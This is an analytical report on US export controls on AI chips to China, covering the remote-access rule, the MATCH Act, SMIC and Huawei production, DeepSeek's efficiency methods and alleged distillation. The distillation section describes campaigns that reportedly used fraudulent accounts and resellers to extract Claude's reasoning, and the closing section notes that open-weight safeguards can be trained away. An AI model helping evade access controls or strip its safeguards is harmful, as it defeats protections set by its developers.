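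"Significant" means a combined performance score above 12 million. An H100 scores 15,824, so the limit is about 758 H100s, or roughly 330 of the newer B200s. This is very little by industry standards. At the rate given earlier for a cluster of 20,000, 758 H100s draw about one megawatt, while Malaysia's 117 data centres have a combined maximum demand of about 23,500 megawatts. Any large AI data centre with important Chinese customers is likely to exceed the limit.

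The limit still allows serious work. DeepSeek reported using about 2.8 million chip-hours to train V3 on H800s, which calculate as fast as H100s. On 758 chips that would take about five months. A Chinese start-up could therefore keep its data-centre provider within the limit and still train a model like V3, which was widely admired in December 2024, but not a frontier model of 2026.

Operators can't avoid the limit just by dividing their chips among several buildings, because it applies to "linked" data centres together, meaning those that share work over a network as a single system. Morrison Foerster adds that an operator may need a licence to change how it uses chips it already has, for example by switching them from Malaysian customers to Chinese ones.

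Data centres that were already serving Chinese companies above the limit have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence. Those that continue without one will "face future export restrictions". This unusual penalty could be effective, because an operator can't make money for long with ageing chips and will need BIS's approval to buy new ones. Morrison Foerster warns that some of the rule's statements about whether past rentals were legal are open to challenge, so the matter may well end up in court.

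The same rule requires a licence for chips going to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil, whoever the data centre's customers are. Companies with American headquarters are exempt only from this requirement. The exemption depends on monthly reports, according to *US curbs China’s remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026). An American cloud company in Johor doesn't need a licence merely because it is in Malaysia, but its supplier needs one if the chips will provide significant computing power to Chinese customers.

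BIS left out the recommendation systems that online shops and social media companies use, because it doesn't consider them a comparable threat. That spares much of the existing business between Chinese internet companies and Southeast Asian data centres.

### How to tell whether it works

Kate Koren, a former Commerce Department official, expects the rule to have a much greater effect than blacklisting any single company, and the reaction in Malaysia suggests investors agree. Data centres and cloud computing made up 35% of the investment Malaysia approved in the first nine months of 2026. A property consultant in Johor says projects dependent on Chinese customers may struggle to raise money (Mustaffa, 2026, *‘Sudden chill amid a boom’*). A Shanghai-based manager thought up to half the capacity already under contract in Southeast Asia "may not happen".

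Cancelled buildings are only indirect evidence, however, because some operators had reserved far more electricity than they had customers for. Rental prices would be a better sign. In September 2024 the Financial Times found that Nvidia's AI chips were cheaper to rent in China than in the United States, which suggests that China was not short of them. If the new rule restricts supply, prices in China should rise relative to American ones during 2027. It would also help to know how many licences BIS grants, because the rule would cause little delay if BIS approved nearly every application.

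The licence requirement depends on what the exporter knows and where the customer has its headquarters, so a Chinese developer that rents chips through an apparently Singaporean company may go unnoticed. BIS has the same problem with front companies in smuggling, but a front company that only rents is easier to replace than a warehouse full of servers. ABC News reports that data centres serving companies from the embargoed countries will have to identify their end users, which should help if someone verifies the information.

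The exception for recommendation systems is another likely loophole. ByteDance runs some of the world's largest recommendation systems and also develops frontier models. Both jobs often use the same chips, and an inspector can't tell from looking at the servers which job they are doing. BIS would need the operator's records or some technical means of telling the workloads apart.

Companies could also get round the limit by splitting work between separate data centres, but mainly for running models. Training a large model needs thousands of chips in constant contact, and the definition of linked data centres covers that arrangement. Copies of a finished model don't need to communicate, so a Chinese company could serve customers from two unconnected groups of chips, one in Thailand and one in Brazil, each below the limit. The rule is therefore better suited to delaying the next Chinese frontier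 model than to limiting how many people can use the current one.

Chinese companies can also use restricted chips in places where shipments don't automatically need a licence from BIS. The Financial Times reported in December 2025 that Tencent had gained access to Blackwell chips through a Japanese company, Datasection. The rule on Chinese customers applies in Japan as it does everywhere, but not every shipment to Japan needs a licence, so BIS would depend on the exporter to recognise when the rule applies. The rule doesn't seem to cover data centres in the United States, because chips that stay in the country are never exported. Closing that gap probably requires the Remote Access Security Act.

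Tighter limits on renting could also bring back some of the smuggling. Epoch AI attributes part of the growth in smuggling between 2024 and 2025 to rule changes that made it more profitable. A return to smuggling would reduce Washington's control, because a cloud company can cut off a customer when BIS objects, but nobody can cut off access to a chip already in Shenzhen. In a related CNAS commentary, Janet Egan and Lennart Heim argue that America should rent AI chips to China rather than sell them. The November rule still allows BIS to license companies that rent chips to Chinese customers, but it is not yet clear how often BIS will do so.

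## Making chips without foreign supply

China wouldn't need smuggled chips or rented servers if its own factories could make enough good AI chips. Huawei and several other Chinese companies already design capable ones. Manufacturing them is harder, because Chinese factories can't buy the best machines for printing circuits and Chinese memory makers are only beginning to produce high-bandwidth memory (HBM).

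### From design to finished processor

A chip designer lays out the circuits with specialised software, most of which comes from American companies. A factory then builds the circuits on a wafer, a disc of silicon 300 millimetres wide. Machines coat the wafer with a thin film and a light-sensitive chemical, a lithography machine projects a pattern onto it, and other machines etch the pattern into the film. The factory repeats this for dozens of layers, checks for defects and cuts the wafer into dies. A packaging plant then mounts one or more dies beside stacks of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) and connects them.

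Chinese companies are much better at some of these steps than others:

| Step | How well China can do it | Main foreign suppliers |
|---|---|---|
| Design | Well | American software companies |
| Lithography | Adequately with imported machines, but not with EUV | ASML (Netherlands), Nikon and Canon (Japan) |
| Coating and etching | Increasingly well, mostly for older kinds of chip | Applied Materials and Lam Research (US), Tokyo Electron (Japan) |
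| Finding defects | Poorly | KLA (US) |
| HBM | Poorly, and in small quantities | SK Hynix and Samsung (South Korea), Micron (US) |
| Packaging | Adequately | TSMC (Taiwan) |

### Why the controls depend on allies

American companies make much of the equipment for coating, etching and inspection, so BIS could restrict those sales on its own, as it did in October 2022. It needed the cooperation of the Dutch and Japanese governments to restrict sales of lithography equipment.

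After the Dutch government blocked the sale of an EUV machine in 2019, Chinese factories turned to deep-ultraviolet (DUV) lithography, an older method that uses longer-wavelength light. In 2023 Japan began requiring licences for 23 kinds of chipmaking equipment, and the Netherlands did the same for ASML's more advanced DUV machines. The Dutch added two older models in 2024. But ASML could still supply many Chinese factories, and IO+'s *ASML caught between US and China over MATCH Act* (2026) reports that Chinese chipmakers bought more than $13 billion worth of DUV machines between 2024 and early 2026. They probably operate more than 300 DUV machines. ASML also provides spare parts, software updates and maintenance.

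A DUV machine can print chips for washing machines or, with extra work, for AI. How much a sale helps China's AI programme therefore depends on how the factory uses the machine, which Dutch officials can't easily check.

The South Korean companies SK Hynix and Samsung make most of the world's HBM. When BIS restricted HBM exports to China in December 2024, it used the foreign direct product rule to cover Korean memory. Huawei had depended on this memory. The technology website Notebookcheck reported on a teardown of Huawei's Ascend 910C processor that found Samsung memory and TSMC dies, which Huawei had obtained through a front company.

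That same month, BIS extended the foreign direct product rule to more chipmaking equipment but exempted Japan and the Netherlands, close allies that were expected to apply their own controls. Many members of Congress think the two countries' controls are too weak.

### The MATCH Act

In April 2026 members of both parties introduced the Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware Act, or MATCH Act. The original bill gave the Netherlands, Japan and other supplier countries 150 days to match American restrictions on Chinese chipmakers. If they didn't, BIS could claim authority over foreign machines that contain American technology. ASML's machines do, because its San Diego subsidiary makes their light sources. The bill would also end servicing of machines already in China.

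A House Republican included a softened version in the annual defence bill on 8 December, according to *US House set to consider defense bill with new China chip restrictions* (Shepardson and Freifeld, 2026). Chris McGuire, a former Biden official, said this version would still ban the use of American technology in several important tools that companies may now sell to China. The House had not voted by 9 December, when the Dutch trade minister left for Washington to lobby against the bill.

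The Dutch government objects mainly to another country deciding what Dutch companies may export, and called the bill's reach unacceptable between partners (Stanciuc, 2026, *Netherlands calls US bid to curb ASML exports unacceptable*). The European Union's trade commissioner, Maroš Šefčovič, also wants allies to agree on export restrictions through consultation (IO+, 2026, *U.S. law affecting ASML may be postponed until 2027*). Dutch critics say Washington has let Nvidia sell advanced chips to China while asking ASML to give up sales. In July, Beijing denounced the plan as a threat to global supply chains (Chow, 2026, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*).

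The commercial damage may be smaller than it appears. China provides about a fifth of ASML's revenue, and the research firm Morningstar estimated that the original bill threatened €5–7 billion of sales. But Morningstar thought ASML could redirect most of that demand to other customers, according to ABC News' *Dutch minister heads to Washington in last-ditch bid to halt ban* (2026). The sovereignty objection is harder to answer, because the United States would use the presence of a few American components as grounds to control a Dutch company's trade.

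Supporters of the bill have a good argument about timing. FDD Action, a Washington advocacy group, calls DUV lithography "the single most controllable choke point in China's AI supply chain". A ban on new sales alone would leave the 300 or so machines running, so the servicing ban would probably have a faster effect. Critics reply that Chinese engineers would take the machines apart and learn to copy them. They may well try, but they already have a strong reason to, and until they succeed their factories would have less working equipment.

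### Advanced chips without EUV

China's largest contract chipmaker, Semiconductor Manufacturing International Corporation (SMIC), makes advanced processors with DUV machines. The difficulty is that the wavelength of the light limits how small the printed details can be. Engineers estimate the limit with this formula:

Half-pitch = *k* × wavelength ÷ numerical aperture

The half-pitch is half the distance from one printed line to the next. The numerical aperture measures how wide a cone of light the lens can focus, and *k* depends on the rest of the process. A *k* of about 0.28 is close to the practical minimum. ASML's best DUV machines use light of 193 nanometres (millionths of a millimetre) and have an aperture of 1.35, so:

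0.28 × 193 ÷ 1.35 = 40 nanometres

Lines printed in one exposure therefore can't be closer than about 80 nanometres. EUV light has a wavelength of 13.5 nanometres. With an aperture of 0.33 and the same *k*, the minimum spacing is about 23 nanometres, though factories usually stay somewhat above that.

The finest wires in a typical "7-nanometre" chip are about 40 nanometres apart. The 7 is the name of a chip generation, not a measurement. A factory with DUV machines can print lines 80 nanometres apart and then print a second set in the gaps. It can also deposit material on both sides of each line and remove the original line, which leaves two thin walls in its place. Repeating this gives four. TSMC used this method to make its first 7-nanometre chips in 2018, without EUV.

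Repeated patterning is slow, and every extra step can misalign a layer or add a defect. If a chip needs 30 extra steps and each leaves 99% of the dies unharmed, 74% survive all 30. At 98% per step, 55% survive. TrendForce (2025), a Taiwanese research firm, relayed a newspaper's judgement that repeated patterning probably hurts SMIC's yield and efficiency enough to make it hard for Chinese AI chips to match American ones on cost.

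SMIC has still made progress. Its newest process, N+3, packs transistors about as densely as TSMC's N6, a 7-nanometre-class process that uses EUV. But N+3 can't match the speed or efficiency of modern processes, according to *SMIC's third-gen 7nm node shows smaller metal pitch than Intel 18A* (Shilov, 2026). *Huawei Kirin 9030 shows SMIC's 7nm gains and ongoing efficiency gap* (Lee, 2026) reports that a teardown of Huawei's Kirin 9030 phone chip, which SMIC makes on N+3, also showed a large efficiency gap. In a data centre, a less efficient chip needs more electricity and cooling for the same work.

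### China's attempts to build the machines

China is also trying to replace ASML. Reuters reported in December 2025 that a team in a secure Shenzhen laboratory had completed an EUV prototype early that year. The machine could generate EUV light but had not made a working chip. The government wanted working chips from it by 2028, but people close to the project thought 2030 more realistic. CSIS's *China’s Localization Drive in Semiconductors Gains Impetus from Allied Chip Export Controls* notes that the builders reportedly included former ASML engineers and used parts from older ASML machines.

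Besides generating EUV light, the machine has to guide it with extremely smooth mirrors, because lenses absorb it, and position thousands of wafers accurately without breaking down. ASML delivered its first prototypes in 2006, and chips made with EUV didn't reach consumers until 2019. The Shenzhen team could be faster because it is copying a design that works, but it can't count on a steady supply of foreign parts.

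A Chinese replacement for DUV machines is closer. The Financial Times reported in September 2025 that SMIC was testing one from the Shanghai start-up Yuliangsheng. If it works reliably, China could keep making 7-nanometre chips without ASML, which would weaken the case for the MATCH Act.

### From wafers to usable chips

Large chips suffer most from a poor manufacturing process, because a single defect can ruin a whole die. Two standard approximations show how much this matters:

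Dies per wafer = (wafer area ÷ die area) − (wafer circumference ÷ √(2 × die area))

Yield = e^(−die area × defects per unit of area)

The second part of the first formula subtracts the incomplete dies around the edge. The table applies both formulas to a 300-millimetre wafer at two invented defect rates. The largest die is the size of Nvidia's H100.

| Die area | Dies per wafer | Good dies with 0.1 defects per cm² | Good dies with 0.5 defects per cm² |
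|---|---|---|---|
| 100 mm² | 640 | 579 | 388 |
| 400 mm² | 143 | 96 | 19 |
| 814 mm² | 63 | 28 | 1 |

With five times as many defects, a factory loses about a third of its good small dies but nearly all of the largest ones. Designers can limit the loss by joining two smaller dies in one package. At the higher defect rate, 19 good dies of 400 mm² make nine double processors, while the design that uses a single large die yields only one. TechInsights' *The $100 Billion Question* predicts that this approach will give Chinese designers reasonable yields. Real yields are higher than those in the table because designers include spare circuits and switch off faulty ones.

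SMIC doesn't publish its yields, but its capacity gives a rough idea of what it could make. SemiAnalysis' *Huawei AI CloudMatrix 384* put SMIC's advanced capacity in 2025 at nearly 50,000 wafers a month. If 20,000 of those went to Huawei each month for 650 mm² AI dies, they would produce about 19.7 million dies a year before defects. With two dies per processor, Huawei could build nearly three million processors a year at a 30% yield, or about one million at 10%.

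Huawei shipped 572,000 AI chips in China in the first half of 2026, an annual rate of about 1.1 million. In this example, a yield of only 12% would be enough to make that many, so SMIC's yields are very low, Huawei gets fewer wafers than the example assumes, or something else is holding back production. Competition for wafers is part of the reason. *China's AI chip race leaves 15 chipmakers chasing SMIC's 7nm capacity* (Liang and Li, 2026) describes SMIC's limited capacity as a more immediate problem for Chinese companies than designing the chips.

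### The shortage of memory

For Huawei itself, memory may be the tighter limit. SemiAnalysis estimated that Huawei shipped about 507,000 Ascend chips in 2024 and would ship 805,000 in 2025, largely by using up 2.9 million dies from TSMC. In September 2025, The Decoder reported that SemiAnalysis expected those dies to run out within nine months. By then SemiAnalysis no longer considered SMIC the main bottleneck. *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* (Patel, Kourabi and colleagues, 2025) instead names high-bandwidth memory (HBM) as the bottleneck in its full title.

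High-bandwidth memory (HBM) is hard to make because the maker has to stack thin memory dies and connect them with thousands of tiny vertical wires. One bad connection can spoil the stack. If a maker adds each layer successfully 99% of the time, 92% of eight-layer stacks work, but at 95% only 66% do. CXMT, China's leading memory maker, has much less experience with this than its Korean competitors.

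Huawei now designs its own memory for the Ascend 950, its current AI processor, but has disclosed little about how many units it can make. It recently raised the price of one version by 60% and told customers that components were scarce, according to The Straits Times' *Huawei set to unveil China's best answer to Nvidia AI chip reign* (2026). Epoch AI considers high-bandwidth memory the main bottleneck and doesn't expect Chinese production to grow fast enough for Huawei to catch up with Nvidia by 2030.

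### A growing share of the Chinese market

The research firm IDC counted AI chips shipped to Chinese data centres in the first half of 2026. TechNode's *Nvidia’s China AI-chip share falls to 34% as Huawei reaches 28%* (2026) gives shares for six suppliers and exact shipments for the top two. The shipments below for the other four are estimates based on their shares.

| Supplier | Share | Chips shipped |
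|---|---|---|
| Nvidia | 34% | 678,000 |
| Huawei | 28% | 572,000 |
| T-Head (Alibaba) | 7% | about 140,000 |
| Cambricon | 5% | about 100,000 |
| Kunlunxin (Baidu) | 4% | about 80,000 |
| Hygon | 3% | about 60,000 |

Nvidia's shipments fell 44% from a year earlier, while Huawei's rose from just over 300,000. Some of Huawei's chips may still have contained TSMC dies, so its figures for the second half of 2026 will be a better test of what SMIC can supply.

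TrendForce forecast an even smaller foreign share, 21% for all of 2026, according to *Huawei and Cambricon tighten grip on China’s AI chip market* (Deng, 2026). It expected Chinese chip suppliers to take 56% and chips designed in-house by Chinese internet companies to take the other 23%. The forecast covered servers over a full year, so it isn't directly comparable with IDC's count.

Chip counts can also mislead because some chips are much faster than others. Epoch AI rates the Ascend 950 at roughly half the performance of an H100. If all of Huawei's chips matched the 950, its shipments would equal about 286,000 H100s. Nvidia's would equal about 100,000 if they were all H20s, or 678,000 if they were all H200s. Without knowing which models Nvidia sold, nobody can tell from IDC's figures which company supplied more computing power.

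Nvidia's lead is much clearer worldwide. The Council on Foreign Relations assumed that Huawei would make two million AI chips in 2026 and four million in 2027. It called these assumptions "very aggressive", and the IDC count suggests that the first was too high. Even on those assumptions, Huawei's chips would provide only 4% as much total computing power as Nvidia's in 2026 and 2% in 2027. Epoch AI also puts the 2026 figure below 4%. Huawei can therefore gain market share in China while falling further behind Nvidia in total output, because Nvidia's chips are improving quickly and most of its customers are elsewhere.

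### Running models and training them

Chinese chips have made the most progress in running trained models. DeepSeek plans to run models on at least 160,000 Ascend 950DT chips at a data centre in Inner Mongolia. But The Straits Times reports that DeepSeek and other leading Chinese labs still rely largely on Nvidia to train their models. Li (2026) describes the same split between running and training models in *China's AI chip share tops 50%, but Nvidia still rules frontier training*.

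The Ascend 950's design helps explain this. The chip reads memory at about 4,000 gigabytes a second, slightly faster than the H100. That figure is calculated from ServerNews' *ИИ-ускорители Huawei Ascend 960DT с 288 Гбайт памяти* (2026), which says the 950's successor, the 960DT, will read memory at 9,600 gigabytes a second, 2.4 times as fast. Like Nvidia's H20, the 950 combines fast memory with slower arithmetic, so it is better suited to running models than to training them. Training also needs thousands of chips to work together for weeks without failing, which DeepSeek couldn't achieve with Huawei's chips in 2025.

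Huawei plans to release the 960DT in the first quarter of 2027, three quarters earlier than announced. It says each generation will double the computing power of the last, so the 960 should roughly match the H100, more than four years after Nvidia began shipping it. An earlier release won't help most customers if Huawei can't make enough chips. Huawei admitted in September that supply falls short of demand, according to *Huawei pulls Ascend roadmap forward again* (Peddie, 2026).

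### Did the controls help Huawei?

CSIS argues in its study of localisation that the controls have mainly sped up China's move to domestic suppliers. The government had long urged Chinese companies to buy domestic chips, but many preferred better foreign ones. The controls made foreign supply unreliable, which gave customers their own reason to switch. Chinese toolmakers' share of their home market rose from about 10–15% before the controls to 25% in 2024 and 35% in 2025. Their share reached 40% in coating and etching.

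CFR, by contrast, argues that SMIC is stuck at 7 nanometres because of the equipment controls, which also limit what Huawei can make. Self-sufficiency was Chinese policy well before 2022. The government began its largest chip programme in 2014 and has put an estimated $150 billion of public money into the industry. It wanted Chinese factories to supply 70% of the country's chips by 2025, but they supplied only about 30%. Without the controls, SMIC could have spent some of that money on EUV machines.

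These two arguments are mostly about different controls. Restrictions on chips gave Huawei customers who would otherwise have bought from Nvidia, while restrictions on equipment and HBM limited how many of them it could serve. Prices and profits fit this explanation, because companies can raise both when demand exceeds supply. In the second quarter of 2026, SMIC ran at 93.7% of capacity, nearly tripled its profit and raised its prices, according to *SMIC posts record $3B quarter and hikes wafer prices* (James, 2026).

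Beijing has also protected its chip market by discouraging purchases of Nvidia's chips, so the American controls aren't the only cause of Huawei's growth. Lifting them might not reverse that growth either. *SMIC’s Q3 net profit more than doubles as domestic chip substitution accelerates* (Ma, 2026), an article in the state-run Global Times, quotes industry observers who call the move to Chinese chips irreversible whether Washington tightens its rules or relaxes them. The newspaper has an interest in making the controls look futile, but the claim is plausible because a company that has been cut off once has good reason to keep a domestic supplier.

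The case for the equipment controls is stronger than the case for the chip controls, at least until China has a working EUV machine. CSIS thinks the toolmakers' gains probably come mainly from equipment for older kinds of chip. SMIC could buy every etching machine it needs from Chinese suppliers and still struggle to get far beyond 7 nanometres without better lithography.

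## Getting more capability from fewer chips

Smuggling, renting and domestic production all give Chinese developers more chips. Developers can also get more out of the chips they have. What a training run achieves depends roughly on this product:

Effective compute = chips × speed per chip × utilisation × time × algorithmic efficiency

Utilisation is the share of a chip's top speed that it reaches in practice, which is usually well under half because chips keep waiting for data. Algorithmic efficiency measures how much capability a developer gets from a given amount of arithmetic. If a new method reaches the same test scores with half the operations, its efficiency is 2. Export controls restrict the number and speed of chips, but a developer can still raise their utilisation, run them for longer and improve the algorithms.

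Suppose a leading lab has 100,000 chips and a follower has 20,000 of the same kind. The follower tunes its software more carefully, trains for longer and finds a better algorithm. With these invented numbers, it recovers a little over half of the difference:

| Factor | Leader | Follower | Follower's running share of the leader's effective compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips | 100,000 | 20,000 | 20% |
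| Utilisation | 35% | 45% | 26% |
| Training time | 90 days | 150 days | 43% |
| Algorithmic efficiency | 1 | 1.5 | 64% |

The extra 60 days have a price, because the follower can't use those chips for experiments or customers in the meantime.

### What V3 cost

DeepSeek's V3 is the best-known case of doing a lot with few chips. According to the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024), the company trained it on 2,048 H800 chips in 2.788 million chip-hours. The main stage used 2.664 million of those chip-hours and took just under two months. At an assumed rental price of $2 per chip-hour, the full training run would cost $5.576 million.

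That number became famous in January 2025, when Nvidia lost almost $600 billion of market value in a day. But it covers only the notional cost of renting chips for the final training run. DeepSeek wrote that the figure excludes earlier research and experiments on architectures, algorithms and data, and it doesn't include salaries either. Developing V3 from scratch would cost much more.

V3's efficiency was also less surprising than it looked. Its main training took about 3.3 × 10^24 operations by the estimate given earlier. Running at full 16-bit speed, 2,048 H800s could have done nearly three times as many in those two months, so utilisation was about 35%. *LLM Architecture, Scaling Laws, and Economics* (2025) applies standard scaling formulas to V3 and predicts about 2.5 million chip-hours, close to what DeepSeek reported.

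### Using part of the model for each word

A conventional "dense" network uses every weight to process every token. DeepSeek divides most of the network into blocks called experts. For each token, a small component called a router scores the experts and sends the token to the few that score highest. The amount of arithmetic then depends on the weights in use, while the model can store what it has learned in all of them.

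The totals for V4-Pro, DeepSeek's larger 2026 model, come from *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), and those for Moonshot's Kimi K3 from *The Capability Convergence Hypothesis* (2026).

| Model | Total weights | Weights used per token | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 671 billion | 37 billion | 5.5% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 1.6 trillion | 49 billion | 3.1% |
| Kimi K3 | 2.8 trillion | 104 billion | 3.7% |

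DeepSeek trained V4-Pro on 33 trillion tokens. By the usual rule of six operations per active weight per token, that took about 9.7 × 10^24 operations, only three times as many as V3. A dense model of the same total size would have needed more than thirty times as many operations as V4-Pro. The estimate is just under 10^25, the threshold at which the EU presumes systemic risk and the US Treasury bans American investment in a Chinese developer. It leaves out later training and some of the arithmetic, so the true total may exceed the threshold. Still, a threshold counted in operations covers fewer capable models as methods improve.

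The saving doesn't extend to memory, because the router may select any expert at any moment. At one byte per weight, K3's weights alone fill the memory of 35 H100s. The experts also sit on different chips, which have to pass tokens back and forth. For V4, DeepSeek splits the experts into small groups and starts calculating on one group while data for the next is still travelling. It tested this on Nvidia and Huawei chips and found that models ran 1.5 to 1.73 times as fast as with ordinary methods.

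### Remembering less

A model generates each token from the earlier ones. It keeps a record of those earlier tokens, called the key-value cache, so that it doesn't have to recalculate everything. In a long conversation, the cache can take up more memory than anything except the weights.

V3 shrinks each token's record to a short list of numbers from which it can rebuild the rest. V4 also merges the records of neighbouring tokens. In some layers it then uses only the merged records that seem most relevant, while in others it merges many more tokens at a time and uses all the results. The most recent tokens stay uncompressed, since they usually matter most. With a million tokens of text, V4-Pro needs 27% of the arithmetic per token and 10% of the cache that DeepSeek's previous model, V3.2, needed. In Moonshot's K3, 69 of the 93 layers instead keep a running summary of fixed size, and only the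 other 24 look back over the whole text.

These methods are more useful in China than elsewhere because high-bandwidth memory is probably Huawei's tightest bottleneck. With a cache a tenth the size, the memory left after loading the model's weights can hold about ten times as many long conversations.

### Shorter numbers

A chip can multiply 8-bit numbers about twice as fast as 16-bit ones, and they take up half the space. But small rounding errors pile up over trillions of steps and can ruin a training run, so DeepSeek used 8 bits for most of V3's heavy multiplication and kept more sensitive calculations at higher precision. DeepSeek describes V3 as the first demonstration of 8-bit training on an extremely large model.

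In V4, the experts' weights have only four bits each. DeepSeek used these coarse weights during the later stages of training so that the model would adapt to them. Today's chips multiply four-bit weights by eight-bit data no faster than they multiply eight-bit weights, so for now the benefit is mostly that the model takes up less memory. DeepSeek thinks future chips could do this multiplication a third more efficiently.

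BIS scores a chip by multiplying its speed by the bit length of its calculations, so a developer who learns to train at 8 bits gets up to twice as many calculations from the same chip without changing its score.

### Moving the work to Huawei

Switching from Nvidia's chips to Huawei's also means rewriting software, because developers have for years tuned their programs for CUDA, Nvidia's software platform. *vLLM*, a popular program for serving models, needs a separate version for Huawei's Ascend chips that replaces large parts of the original. *On the Limitations of Non-GPU AI Accelerators for Large-Model Inference* (2026) finds that this version has only some of the features available on Nvidia hardware, and that these vary by release.

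DeepSeek has published some of its software for Huawei's Ascend chips so that other teams can use it. On 30 September 2026 it released Ascend versions of several of its programming tools, and on 1 December it published DeepInfer, the code with which it serves its own customers on Ascend. The model it serves this way is V4.1 Flash, according to TechNode's *DeepSeek opens production inference code for Huawei Ascend chips* (2026). DeepSeek wants to help other teams use domestic chips, according to Chu's *Domestic computing shares rise as DeepSeek open-sources inference code* (2026). It also has selfish reasons. Shan and Patel (2026) point out in *The Huawei-DeepSeek Symbiosis* that DeepSeek can't buy all the compute it needs, while Huawei has no leading AI lab to prove its chips. They expect DeepSeek to rely mainly on Huawei's hardware and software by 2027 or 2028.

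The evidence on training is thinner. In June the Shenzhen government announced that a Huawei-led team had used 1,000 Ascend 910C chips to post-train DeepSeek's 1.6-trillion-weight model (James, 2026, *Huawei-led team claims it post-trained DeepSeek's 1.6-trillion-parameter model*). Post-training adjusts a model after its main training. The team adjusted all the weights, which is harder than the common shortcut of changing a few. But post-training took only 5,000 of the 2.788 million chip-hours used to train DeepSeek's V3. It takes far more for newer models, but success at post-training is still weak evidence that a team could keep tens of thousands of chips working together for months.

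DeepSeek's next model may provide a better test. TechNode's *DeepSeek reportedly plans to train V5 model on Huawei Ascend chips* (2026) relays a Chinese newspaper's report, based on unnamed industry sources, that the company will use Ascend chips for its next generation. DeepSeek gave up on a similar attempt in 2025, so the plan remains doubtful until the model appears.

### Learning from another company's model

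Distillation means training one model, the student, on the outputs of another, the teacher. In the 2015 version that gave the method its name, the student learns to match the probabilities that the teacher assigns to each possible answer. Outsiders generally can't see all those probabilities in a closed model, but they can buy access to it, collect its written answers and train their own model to produce similar ones. Interconnects prefers to call this synthetic data in *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* A teacher can also grade the student's outputs or generate exercises for it.

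Labs routinely distil their own models. DeepSeek improved V3's reasoning with answers from its R1 model. For V4, it trained separate specialist models in mathematics, coding and other fields, then used them to correct a single student model as it generated text. The dispute is about distilling a competitor's model in violation of its terms of service.

In February 2026 OpenAI told the House select committee on China that DeepSeek had used third-party services to disguise its access to OpenAI's models. Later that month Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, another Chinese developer, of extracting Claude's abilities through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Anthropic doesn't sell access in China, so the labs allegedly went through resellers, one of which ran more than 20,000 accounts at once. When Anthropic released a new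 model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to the new model within a day. The accusation against Alibaba came in June. The Jerusalem Post's *Anthropic disrupts Russian, Chinese AI campaigns targeting its Claude models* gives the figures Anthropic published in September.

| Company | Exchanges with Claude, according to Anthropic |
|---|---|
| DeepSeek | More than 150,000 |
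| Moonshot | More than 3.4 million |
| MiniMax | More than 13 million |
| Alibaba (May to July 2026) | More than 151 million |

Some of DeepSeek's alleged requests asked Claude to write out the reasoning behind a finished answer. Others asked for harmless replies to politically sensitive questions, which would help a company whose chatbot must pass a test on "core socialist values".

In September, NSA, CISA and FBI's *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026) added StepFun and Z.ai to the companies accused of distillation. It calls distillation the "critical core" of these companies' development and says Beijing probably knew about it. It also calls the $5.6 million figure for V3 misleading because it omits the cost of distilled data.

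The agencies have intelligence they can't publish, but some of what they did publish is inconsistent. They list GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 among the models that DeepSeek distilled between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3, but those two models came out in August and September 2025. The agencies may have meant later updates of V3 and R1. Of the models on the list, only a few GPT-4 models existed when the original V3 was released in December 2024.

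They also allege that Moonshot used a significant amount of data from Claude Fable 5 to train Kimi K3. Fable 5 was on sale for only about 18 days before Moonshot announced K3, counting the interruption in June, so the data could have helped with the final stages of training, but hardly with the main training.

Chinese state media responded in *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance* (Chen and Zhang, 2026), which quotes Tian Feng, a former research head at the Chinese AI company SenseTime. Tian notes that the whole industry uses distillation and accuses Anthropic of trying to "kick away the ladder". Alibaba hadn't answered the newspaper's request for comment. In September, Beijing threatened countermeasures if Washington tried to constrain Chinese models, according to *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks* (Martindale,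 2026).

### How much does distillation transfer?

Anthropic argues that Chinese labs' progress depends "in significant part" on American models, and that their success is therefore not evidence against chip controls. A lab also needs chips to distil those models at scale, because it still has to train its own model on their outputs. Anthropic has a commercial interest in this conclusion and has long supported the controls.

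*Distillation Aint What It Used To Be* (2026) takes nearly the opposite view. It argues that a frontier model's answers give a student model a very good start at reasoning, but that they are far from the main reason for Chinese progress and losing them wouldn't slow the labs much. Interconnected's *Why do some Chinese AI labs distill* predicts that losing them would cause a temporary setback and hurt independent labs most, because large technology companies have plenty of their own data.

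The number of exchanges doesn't show how much labs gained from copying Claude. If an exchange averages 2,000 tokens, Alibaba's 151 million come to about 300 billion tokens, less than 1% of what DeepSeek used to train V4-Pro. But a model probably learns far more from a worked solution to a hard coding problem than from the same amount of ordinary web text. DeepSeek, one of China's best labs, has by far the smallest count in Anthropic's figures, which is some evidence that copying Claude isn't what separates the good labs from the rest. However, Anthropic can't see what DeepSeek did with other companies' models.

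To measure the effect of distillation properly, a lab would have to train the same model with and without the teacher model's answers. Until someone does that at frontier scale, it seems safest to treat distillation as a shortcut to skills that a released model already has. It saves a trailing lab time and experiments, but the lab can't use it to learn how to build capabilities that no teacher model has yet.

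### Copies that nobody can recall

Anthropic can cut off a fraudulent user by closing the account, but nobody can cut off users who have downloaded a model's weights. Moonshot put K3's weights online on 26 July 2026, and from then on anyone in Moscow or Tehran could download them. If Moonshot took the file down, by choice or on Beijing's orders, existing copies would work as well as before. Users can also retrain a copy to remove its safeguards.

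A country with few chips can't offer K3 to millions of people, but a smaller model may be enough. DeepSeek also published V4-Flash, which has 284 billion weights. At about four bits each, they take up about 142 gigabytes, which fits on a single server. DeepSeek says that Flash, in its most thorough mode, reasons about as well as GPT-5.2, an American frontier model from late 2025.

As of mid-2026, open models are weaker than the leading closed models at some of the most dangerous tasks. Woodward and Rogoyski report that K3 scored 32% on a test of writing working attacks on a web browser's code, compared with 24% for the best earlier open model. On a longer simulated attack, it reached step 17 on average, while the leading American models reached 28.5. It finished once in ten attempts, and the strongest closed models finished six or seven times. Testers had switched off the American models'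 outer safeguards, so ordinary customers would have got less from them. But each open release permanently raises the capability available to everyone.

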